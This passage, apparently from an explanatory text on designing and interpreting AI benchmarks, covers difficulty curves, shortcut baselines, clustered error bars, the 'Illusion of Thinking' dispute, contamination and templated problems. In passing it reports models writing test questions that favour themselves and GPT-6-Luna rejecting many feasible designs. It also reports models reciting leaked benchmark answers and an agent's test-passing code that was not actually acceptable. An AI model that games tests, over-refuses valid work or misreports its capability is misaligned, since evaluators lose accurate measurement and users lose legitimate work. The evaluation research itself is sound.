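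They conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves. This is plausible, especially as the prompt encouraged the models to write questions they could answer and their rivals couldn't. But the filter would produce a similar pattern by itself. If two equally good models can each answer a different, random half of all questions, and one keeps only the questions it can answer, that model will score 100% on its own set and the other about 50%, even if neither has any skill at choosing questions. Either way, a developer who has a model write scripts and then uses the same model to filter them should expect the finished test to favour that model.

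Gould and colleagues also point out that all the models could share a weakness that none of them writes questions about. Filtering only selects from tasks that have already been proposed, so people should add some ideas of their own.

### A review form

Reviewers disagree about interest more than about correctness, so a useful form has several narrow questions, with each answer recorded separately. The form below is for a whole task family. Reviewers fill it in after the correctness review, while looking at about ten sample items and the three most similar existing tasks.

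| Question | Who answers | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| What skill would a low score show to be weak, and who would act on that? | Someone who uses or studies the skill | Nobody can name a skill or a use |
| What does this task add to the three most similar ones? | Someone who knows existing benchmarks | Only the names, wording or numbers differ |
| What will each of these models score? Give a range. | Every reviewer, before seeing any results | Everyone gives the same narrow range and a trial run confirms it |
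| What makes the hard setting hard? | Someone who has solved a few hard items by hand | Only length or tedium, unless that is the skill |
| Do the models' scores differ by more than chance, and can a simple shortcut explain them? | The person who runs the trial | A shortcut explains the scores |
| Would you spend money to run this? Why? | Every reviewer | Most say no |

At least three people, none of them the script's author, should review each family without seeing one another's answers or knowing who wrote the script. The batch should include a few controls, such as the addition script and some familiar benchmark tasks. If a reviewer rates the addition script as very interesting, the organiser should find out why before using that person's other ratings.

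Reviewers can usually settle factual disagreements by looking at the evidence. If one says the task is new and another knows of an existing version, they can compare the two. Evidence is less likely to settle whether the task is worth running, so the organiser should record the split on that question instead of pressing for a consensus. A majority vote of three works well in clear cases. If 80% of all possible reviewers would accept a task, a panel of three accepts it 90% of the time. But if only 40% would, the panel still accepts it 35% of the time, so a two-to-one vote is a poor guide to what another panel would decide.

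A small trial run often settles a split vote better than more discussion. If one reviewer predicts that a leading model will score below 50% and the others expect over 90%, a hundred items will usually show who was right. The organiser should keep the task family if the result surprises most of the panel and the answer key still looks correct when rechecked. If the only remaining reason to keep it is that one model fails it, the organiser should leave it out of any comparison that includes that model.

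## Reading the scores: difficulty, guessing baselines and error bars

A generator with a difficulty setting can produce a *difficulty curve*, which plots a model's accuracy against that setting. Suppose two models answer items from the box-swap script with four boxes and get these (invented) scores:

| Number of swaps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 98% | 90% | 27% | 25% | 68% |
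| Model B | 72% | 70% | 68% | 66% | 64% | 68% |

The averages are the same, but the models seem to fail for different reasons. Model A tracks the boxes well up to 8 swaps and is close to guessing at 16. Model B's errors hardly depend on the number of swaps, so they probably have some other cause, such as a misread instruction. The average also depends on which settings the developer chose. Averaged over only the three easiest settings, A would lead 96% to 70%, and over only the two hardest, B would lead 65% to 26%.

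### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues tested models on an easy and a hard version of most tasks in Reasoning Gym. These are the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the leading reasoning models of the time:

| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

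They call this a "difficulty cliff" and suggest that the models may be applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. But with only two settings, we can't tell whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually. The largest drop, in the code category, is also the least reliable because that category has only two tasks. One of them has the faulty scorer that never runs the program on the model's proposed input, so some of the drop could come from correct answers marked wrong.

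The labels "easy" and "hard" aren't always right. The small Sudokus have 8 to 12 blank cells in the easy version but only 6 to 10 in the hard one. In other tasks the hard version is mostly longer. The number-sorting task, for example, goes from at most 10 numbers to at least 50.

Sileo and colleagues ran a similar test on Reasoning Core in 2026, with several difficulty levels per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash, in its high-reasoning mode, averaged below 0.75 on 18 of the 50 tasks and below 0.90 on 32. On the remaining 18 tasks, where it averaged at least 0.90, its instant mode averaged only 0.61, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model about five times as large, averaged 0.62 in instant mode. Extra reasoning helped much more than extra size on these tasks, although the comparison exaggerates the benefit of reasoning because it covers only tasks on which the high-reasoning mode did well. Sileo and colleagues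 also limited each output to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so some of the low scores may come from replies that were cut off.

More recent models appear in an engineering test from October 2026. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, generated problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. Their script computes the limit c and picks a load or speed d at a chosen distance from it:

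> m = d/c − 1

If m is positive, the design is impossible and the model should decline to solve it. The closer m is to zero, the more precisely the model has to calculate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, some of them only 0.01% beyond the limit, and wrongly rejected none of the 70 possible ones. Because neither model made a mistake, the test can't show how small the margin must be before they start to fail.

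On one set of beams, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six designs that were 0.03% beyond the limit and all six that were 0.1% beyond it. This doesn't establish a general threshold, because the model missed some larger violations in other sets.

Claude Opus 5 resembled Model B. It rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main set and accepted some that were 10% to 30% beyond collapse. But it calculated the limits precisely when Yang and Wang asked for them separately. On a new set of designs, it accepted some impossible ones when asked for a full solution, but rejected all of them when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible. A model can therefore score low across a whole curve because of the form of the question, even when it has the skill that the setting controls.

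Missing replies need a separate count so that readers can tell them from wrong answers. Of the 20 impossible beams, Gemini 4 Argon correctly rejected 3, wrongly accepted 2 and gave no answer for 15, ten of them because the call reached a 45-minute time limit. Yang and Wang score the missing replies as misses but also report how many there were.

### What a model can score without the skill

In the box-swap script, a model could ignore the swaps and always name the box where the target started. This works whenever all k swaps miss the target, which happens with probability (1 − 2/n)^k for n boxes, as before. With three swaps, the shortcut is right at least 22% of the time with 5 boxes and at least 73% of the time with 20.

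These are minimum figures because the target can also leave its box and return. The shortcut's exact accuracy is

> b = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 2/(n − 1))^k

| Boxes | Random guess | Starting box, 3 swaps | Starting box, 10 swaps | Starting box, 30 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 52% | 17% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 73% | 36% | 8% |

Adding boxes makes a random guess less likely to be right, but with three swaps it makes the shortcut much more accurate. Scores could therefore rise as boxes are added, so it is safer to plot the best known shortcut's score on the same chart as the model's.

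A common adjustment puts the shortcut at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

> adjusted score = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the model's accuracy. With three swaps, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.71 with 5 boxes but only 0.26 with 20. This adjustment assumes that the model falls back on the shortcut whenever it can't work out the answer. A more direct check is to score only the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

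Other shortcuts may be harder to think of than the starting-box one. Sileo and colleagues recommend testing simple baselines that always give the most common answer or use only surface features of the prompt, such as its words, length or formatting. If a baseline scores well above chance, the developer should remove the cue, rebalance the answers or drop that version of the task. Their automatic smoke tests don't check for these shortcuts.

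Yang and Wang found a strong cue in the problems from their own earlier study. They measured how well the stated load or speed alone separated impossible designs from possible ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible design has a larger number than a randomly chosen possible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The earlier problems scored between 0.94 and 1.00, so rejecting designs with large numbers would have worked almost perfectly. The new problems scored between 0.48 and 0.57.

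The test also needed possible designs because a model that rejects everything would catch every impossible one. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 possible beams and disks.

### Error bars for items and for generators

Suppose a test has 40 generators with 250 items each, and a model answers 60% of the 10,000 items correctly. The *standard error* estimates how far such a score typically falls from the true value because of chance. If all the items are independent, it is

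> √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

But the model probably does well on some generators and badly on others. If the scores of the 40 generators have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error based on generators is

> 25 / √40 ≈ 4 percentage points

The standard error of 0.5 percentage points applies to the model's score on new items from the same 40 generators. (It is slightly too large, because every generator contributes exactly 250 items. Correcting for that gives about 0.4.) The standard error of 4 points applies to the wider skill, and treats the 40 generators as a sample of all those somebody could have written. A 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so the score would be 59% to 61% for these generators and 52% to 68% for the skill.

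More items help only with the narrower question. With 2,500 items per generator, the 0.5 would fall to about 0.16, but the 4 would barely change. Halving the 4 would take 160 generators. The calculation also assumes that the generators are a random sample of tasks that test the skill, which they rarely are. If a language model wrote the generators and many are near-duplicates, the real uncertainty is larger.

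Statisticians call the larger figure a *clustered* standard error, because it treats items from one generator as a group whose results tend to be correlated. Repeated attempts at one item also form a group. Asking 500 questions 20 times each gives 10,000 replies, but far less information about new questions than 10,000 separate items would. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such calculations, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with applying the method to language models. *evalci* reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the simple ones that people usually publish.

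A comparison between two models can be much more precise than either model's score. Suppose each model's scores on 40 generators have a standard deviation of 25 points, and model A beats model B by 5 points on average. If the models were tested on different generators, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If they took the same test, a researcher can subtract B's score from A's on each generator and use the spread of the 40 differences. Generators that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.9 between the models' scores, the differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points and the standard error of the gap falls to 1.8, which makes the 5-point lead fairly convincing. Scripts make this *paired comparison* easy because the same seeds give every model the same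 items.

Every point on a difficulty curve needs an error bar as well. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 16 points with 10 items, 10 points with 25 and 3.5 points with 200. Small samples can still reveal a very large change. Fable 5.1's six rejections out of six are compatible with a true rate of 61% to 100%, and its zero out of six with a rate of 0% to 39%. These ranges don't overlap, so the change is probably real, although its exact size and position are uncertain.

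### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about difficulty curves began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four scalable puzzles, with 25 samples per setting. Two of the puzzles caused most of the controversy:

- **Tower of Hanoi** has a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The model must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
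- **River Crossing** has N actors and their N agents, who must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Close to that point, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

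Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the language model Claude Opus. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original study had included such puzzles and marked every reply to them as a failure.

He also argued that the Tower of Hanoi task measured how much a model would write. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks, and some models stopped early with a remark about keeping the answer short. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded. He acknowledged that he had run few trials. The program is also a textbook example, so a model could have memorized it.

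The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and the revised version of Apple's paper keeps only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen notes that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how long their answers could be. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255, which a decision to keep the answer short wouldn't explain.

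Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When all the puzzles were solvable, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest puzzle had five pairs and a boat for three. Boat size explains most of this. In a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two steps for any number of pairs. With five pairs and three seats, there are very few valid routes. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as the number of boxes can be in the swap script.

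The remaining disagreement is about what a steep curve means. Suppose a model makes each Tower of Hanoi move correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain Apple's Tower of Hanoi data. It would make scores collapse as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But if the first mistake typically came around move 40, a model would fail about 40% of the 31-move puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

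Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up together as a task gets longer, and that the model fails when their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy a at task length c is

> a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

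> a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 30, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Accuracy stays flat and then drops as length increases, without any change in how the model works.

They tested this on eight scripted tasks with three models and about 200 samples per setting. In their version of Tower of Hanoi, the prompt states exactly how to find each move, so the model has nothing to plan. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the curve well. They take this as evidence that accumulated slips, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the drop. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying the procedure doesn't help, but read it as a sign of a deeper limitation. The two sides agree on much of the evidence and differ partly over whether carrying out a long procedure without slips counts as reasoning.

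The good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a version of the formula with independent errors fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed method, which suggests that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. In a better test, Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place during multiplication, which should make it easier to attend to the right digits. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

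Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the experiment to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again report sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They argue that genuine reasoning should decline gradually and that an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. But they also give the formula behind the Tower of Hanoi table above, which shows that a constant error rate can produce a sharp collapse. They place the threshold where the curve falls most steeply, but every falling curve has such a point, so locating it doesn't help identify the cause.

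The drops in score have held up: several groups found them on solvable puzzles, and the drop in Tower of Hanoi remained even when answers were short. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs have not held up, nor has the assumption that bigger puzzles are harder. The broad conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow from the curves, because an accumulation of small errors can produce the same shape. The thresholds also come from particular models from 2025 and early 2026, working without tools, so a figure such as "8 disks" shouldn't be quoted as a limit of current models.

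## Trade-offs against hand-written benchmarks

Most well-known benchmarks consist of questions people wrote one at a time or tasks they collected from real work, such as bug reports for public software. These hand-written benchmarks differ from scripted tests in cost, the errors they contain, how easily models can learn the answers in advance, how long they stay useful and how closely they resemble real work.

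### Cost per item

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on expert subjects, from mathematics to ancient languages. Texas A&M University (2026), which employs one of the contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 researchers worked on it, or about one researcher for every two and a half questions.

Checking questions also takes a lot of work. Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs based on real bug reports, to compare coding models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose those 500. That is about 5,100 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept.

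Questions written by a language model are far cheaper than hand-written ones. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, in which a model writes questions from a short description of an ability and then checks its own answers. With GPT-4o mini, a question cost about half a cent and took about 24 seconds. With the larger GPT-4o, it cost about 8 cents.

With a script, nearly all the work comes before the first item. If writing and reviewing a script takes F hours, and writing and reviewing one item by hand takes h hours, the script takes less time for any test with more than F/h items. For example, if F is 8 and h is 0.5 (invented but plausible figures), the script saves time on tests with more than 16 items.

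This comparison overstates the script's advantage, because all its items test the same skill. In 320 hours, a team could write 40 scripts or 640 separate questions. The questions could cover a much wider range of skills, and generating more items from the same 40 scripts would hardly reduce the uncertainty about a broader ability. Scripts save the most money when a test needs many items on a few skills, or fresh items for every round of testing.

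Each new model's replies also have to be scored. A program can do this with almost no extra work, whereas human graders have to start again.

### Wrong answers in hand-written tests

Expert questions are hard to check because few people can answer them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample of this size, the true share among such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%. These figures don't apply to the whole exam, because the review was limited to text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer.

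Some of the questions were also faulty. Three described imaginary universes too loosely to determine an answer. The answer to another, about metal fatigue, depends on the maximum number of load cycles the solver assumes. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of the 90 questions in their main study and corrected the reference answers to 14 of the rest.

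Because some reference answers are wrong, a model that answered all of those 99 questions correctly would score only about 84%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified ran into both faulty marking and leaked answers, and in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. In this benchmark, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

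| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives |
| The tests check features outside the description | 18.8% | The description covers one bug and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 it didn't check may contain more. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, already close to that limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

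Model-written questions have errors too. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand and found three wrong answers and three confusing questions, for an error rate of 7.5%.

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages, even with the audit that found defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks, because each review counted different things and most looked at questions of very different difficulty. The methods differ more clearly in how errors are repaired. Someone who knows the physics has to correct sixteen wrong physics answers one by one, whereas a programmer can correct a script once.

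### Leaked questions and answers

The second reason OpenAI gave was contamination. The bug reports and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized details of each problem, in exchanges of up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one exact repair from a short snippet of the problem's description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another problem's description and repair, including line numbers, from only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it.

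*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measured the leakage of benchmark questions in four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns models into assistants. The researchers gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with their correct answers, although none of these had been in the input. One reproduced a typing error, "examble", from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and its reference answer matched.

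They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

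The model with the highest average fell to last place. The recitations are strong evidence that the test items were in the training data, but the adjusted scores don't estimate what the models could do if they hadn't seen those items. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91% to 17%, though it could presumably have solved many of those school mathematics problems without having seen them. The method can also leave scores too high, because it misses items that a model has learned but doesn't recite word for word.

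Changing a familiar task is another way to look for contamination. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 programming tasks and 62.5% of modified versions of them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* attributes the drops to overfitting, though some of the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

### Turning a hand-written problem into a template

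A template is a small generator that keeps the structure of one existing problem and replaces some of its details with variables. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early and influential example, has 100 templates based on 100 GSM8K problems. *LPDS* (2026) describes each template as specifying the variables, the constraints on their values and a step-by-step solution, so a program can fill in new names and numbers and calculate the new answer. The models of 2024 handled new names fairly well but were more sensitive to new numbers. Their scores also dropped substantially when the problem included an extra fact that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

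Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, did the same for harder problems from American mathematics contests. In one of them, two cities are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from city A at 18 miles per hour, and Beth sets off from city B at the same time at 12 miles per hour. The question is how far from city A they meet. Making the template took four steps:

1. Work out how the answer depends on the numbers. The cyclists share the distance in proportion to their speeds.
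2. Replace some numbers with variables and give each a range. Alicia's speed becomes X, between 10 and 20, and Beth's becomes Y = 30 − X.
3. Write the answer as a formula, here 45X / (X + Y), and check it by hand.
4. Decide how to round the numbers and the answer.

The formula gives the original answer, 27 miles, when X = 18, and 18 miles when X = 12. Yao and colleagues could turn 86 of 100 contest problems into templates, which suggests roughly how much a hand-written test loses in conversion. The problems were all mathematical, so the share that could be converted would probably be much lower for questions about history or law.

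They tested up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. If c₁ to c₅ are 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, a problem's scores are

> loose = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) / 5
>
> strict = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅

The loose score is the share of versions that the model solves. The strict score is 1 only if it solves them all. These are the average falls from the original scores for six small models, as a percentage of the original score:

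| Contest | Fall in the loose score | Fall in the strict score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 15% | 48% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 59% |
| AIME 2025 | 14% | 73% |

The loose score is a better guide than the strict score to whether a model depends on the original numbers, although Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and emphasise how far it falls below the original score. The strict score requires five correct replies and the original score requires only one, so the strict score would usually be lower even if the new numbers made no difference. A model that independently gets each version right 80% of the time would have a loose score of 80% and a strict score of only 33%. On AIME 2024, for example, Light-R1-7B-DS scored 40.8% on the original problems, 40.6% on the loose measure and 23.8% on the strict one, so it was unreliable but did about as well with new numbers as with the original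 ones.

The strict score is still useful as a measure of reliability. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a loose score of 87.0% and a strict score of 76.7%. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across all the versions, the strict score would have been closer to 50%, so it must have failed repeatedly on particular problems.

People can also write the variants by hand. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote new questions to avoid leaks and grouped them into families of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and a whole family. Part of that fall comes from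 requiring several correct replies instead of one. Each family also began with a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four attempts, so 85.8% isn't an estimate of how reliably models handle easy questions in general.

### When fresh numbers don't help

A template produces new items, but a model may already have learned the template. In the cycling problem, the two speeds always add to 30, so the answer is always 1.5 times Alicia's speed. A model that had practised on enough versions could learn to multiply by 1.5 and get full marks under both loose and strict scoring, without working out where the cyclists meet.

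Changing the numbers in a problem stops memorised answers from working only if the answer changes too, but the answer to another *VAR-MATH* template is always the same. The problem is to find the angle between two lines with given slopes, originally 2 and 1/3, which gives 45 degrees. To keep the answer simple, *VAR-MATH* always sets the second slope so that the angle is 45 degrees. A model that remembers only the original answer will therefore get every version right.

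Learning a template is a bigger problem when the template is narrow. A model that can answer every item from a two-digit addition script has learned two-digit addition, the skill the script is meant to test, but a model that learns to multiply Alicia's speed by 1.5 has learned only a fact about one template. The risk is greatest when a narrow template is used to measure a broad ability, and when a developer trains on the published generator itself.

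Contamination is also harder to detect in rewritten questions. A common check compares a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the model does worse on later material, it probably memorised some of the earlier material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of about 2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made directly from the papers' abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points on one set of papers and 0.7 to 2.3 points on another.

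They conclude that the rewriting kept the models from recognising text they had been trained on. This may make the test better, since a model can't use what it doesn't recognise. But it also means that if scores didn't fall, that isn't evidence that the source material was new to the model. The date of a script-generated item is even weaker evidence, because an item generated this morning is newer than any training data, but its template could have been public for years.

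### Saturation

A generator's difficulty settings ought to keep it useful for longer than a fixed set of questions. The best evidence on this so far is inconclusive. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and measured how hard it was to tell their top five models apart:

> S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. When the gap is small compared with the chance variation, S is close to 1 and the benchmark is saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

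Akhtar and colleagues hypothesized that benchmarks without templates resist saturation better than templated ones. They compared 46 untemplated benchmarks with 14 templated ones and found no significant difference in saturation (p = 0.10). Templating also had no reliable effect when they analyzed all the factors together. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, although they warn that age makes such comparisons difficult.

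The study included only 14 templated benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. It also used published scores for each test in its existing form, so it couldn't show what happens when developers raise a generator's difficulty setting. Being able to raise the difficulty this way is the main advantage of using a script.

The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items as the effective test size. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.81 with 10,000 items, which counts as high saturation, but about 0.13 with a million items, which counts as low. A script could generate the extra items in an afternoon without making the task more relevant.

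Raising the difficulty is more useful, as long as the harder items still test the same skill. In a card-swap script, changing one number can increase the swaps from 10 to 100. Replacing a hand-written exam requires experts who can think of harder questions, and models may learn to answer those too. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, three leading models reached the correct final answer 65% of the time on 79 of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

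A stricter scoring rule can also keep an existing test useful for longer. The five best models score between 96% and 98% on a single try at Humanity's First Exam, which leaves little room to compare them, but their consistency scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

### Relation to real work

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A test called "planning" may measure only the ability to rearrange blocks described in text. Reading the code won't settle whether the name fits, because code without errors can still produce a test whose name is too broad. Researchers have to compare the scores with something outside the test, such as performance in a job that requires planning.

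The case for hand-written tasks is that real work combines skills in ways a script's author may not anticipate. An engineer fixing a program has to understand a vague complaint, find the relevant file among thousands, follow the project's conventions and avoid breaking anything else. A model could do well on generated tasks that test each skill separately and still fail to combine them.

In 2024, Yen, Gao and colleagues tested dozens of models on *HELMET*, a collection of tasks that involve long texts. Scores on simple synthetic tasks, such as finding one planted sentence in a long text, did not reliably predict scores on more realistic tasks such as summarising. Many models had nearly perfect scores on the planted-sentence task, so it couldn't have separated them well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against easy synthetic tasks than against synthetic tasks in general.

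Scripted tasks help explain why a model fails. If a model fails a large repair task, it may have misread the complaint, forgotten a file name or understood the code poorly, or the test may be unfair. With a script, a researcher can change one thing, such as the number of files the model must track, and see whether the score changes. A low score on a skill that a job clearly requires is good reason to doubt that the model can do the job, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can, because the job requires other skills too.

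Realistic tasks can also give misleading results if a program grades them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in its August 2025 *Research Update* using 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests for their own solutions. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed these tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that a project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work.

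Four of the 15 passed all the tests. One of these still had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four submissions is a small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance that none of these four were. The submissions also came from an early-2025 model in a basic setup, both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's staff, not the original developers, judged the work. But the kinds of fault are still informative, because tests of a program's behaviour can't show whether its documentation is clear.

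A task usually gets into a benchmark only if it is practical to grade. That excludes much of the work in long projects, such as deciding what to investigate next or writing a plan that colleagues will find useful. Models also tend to do better when they can check their own progress, and tasks that are easy to check are convenient for training. Benchmarks may therefore contain too many tasks that suit models and overstate how well they would handle a long project.

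This bias is most severe in script-generated tasks, because a program must be able to compute an answer or a check for every item. Hand-written tasks with automatic scoring share it to a lesser degree. Grading only the outcome of a large task partly remedies it. An agent that has to reach an ambitious research goal must set priorities and manage its time, even if the score depends only on the final result.

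### What a high correlation means

Agreement with an established test is another kind of evidence. Yuan and colleagues ran 21 models on tests that BenchMaker wrote and on human-made tests of the same abilities. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For comparison, it includes tests that the model BenchMaker uses wrote from a simple prompt, without BenchMaker's checks.

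| Ability | Human-made test | BenchMaker | Simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Language understanding | MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.95 | 0.84 |

These results are impressive for questions that cost half a cent each. The checks made a large difference in mathematics, where many of the answers in the simpler test were wrong.

But a high correlation across 21 models is easy to achieve if the models range from weak to strong. Almost any sensible test will put the strong ones ahead, even if it can't separate two models of similar ability. The human-made tests also only approximate real work. If they omit the parts of a job that are hard to grade, a generated test that agrees with them will probably omit those parts too. BenchMaker's questions come from a language model, not scripts, so the result doesn't show how well scripted tests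 would agree with human-made ones.

### Choosing and combining tests

The right test depends on the question a researcher wants to answer:

| Question | Suitable test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
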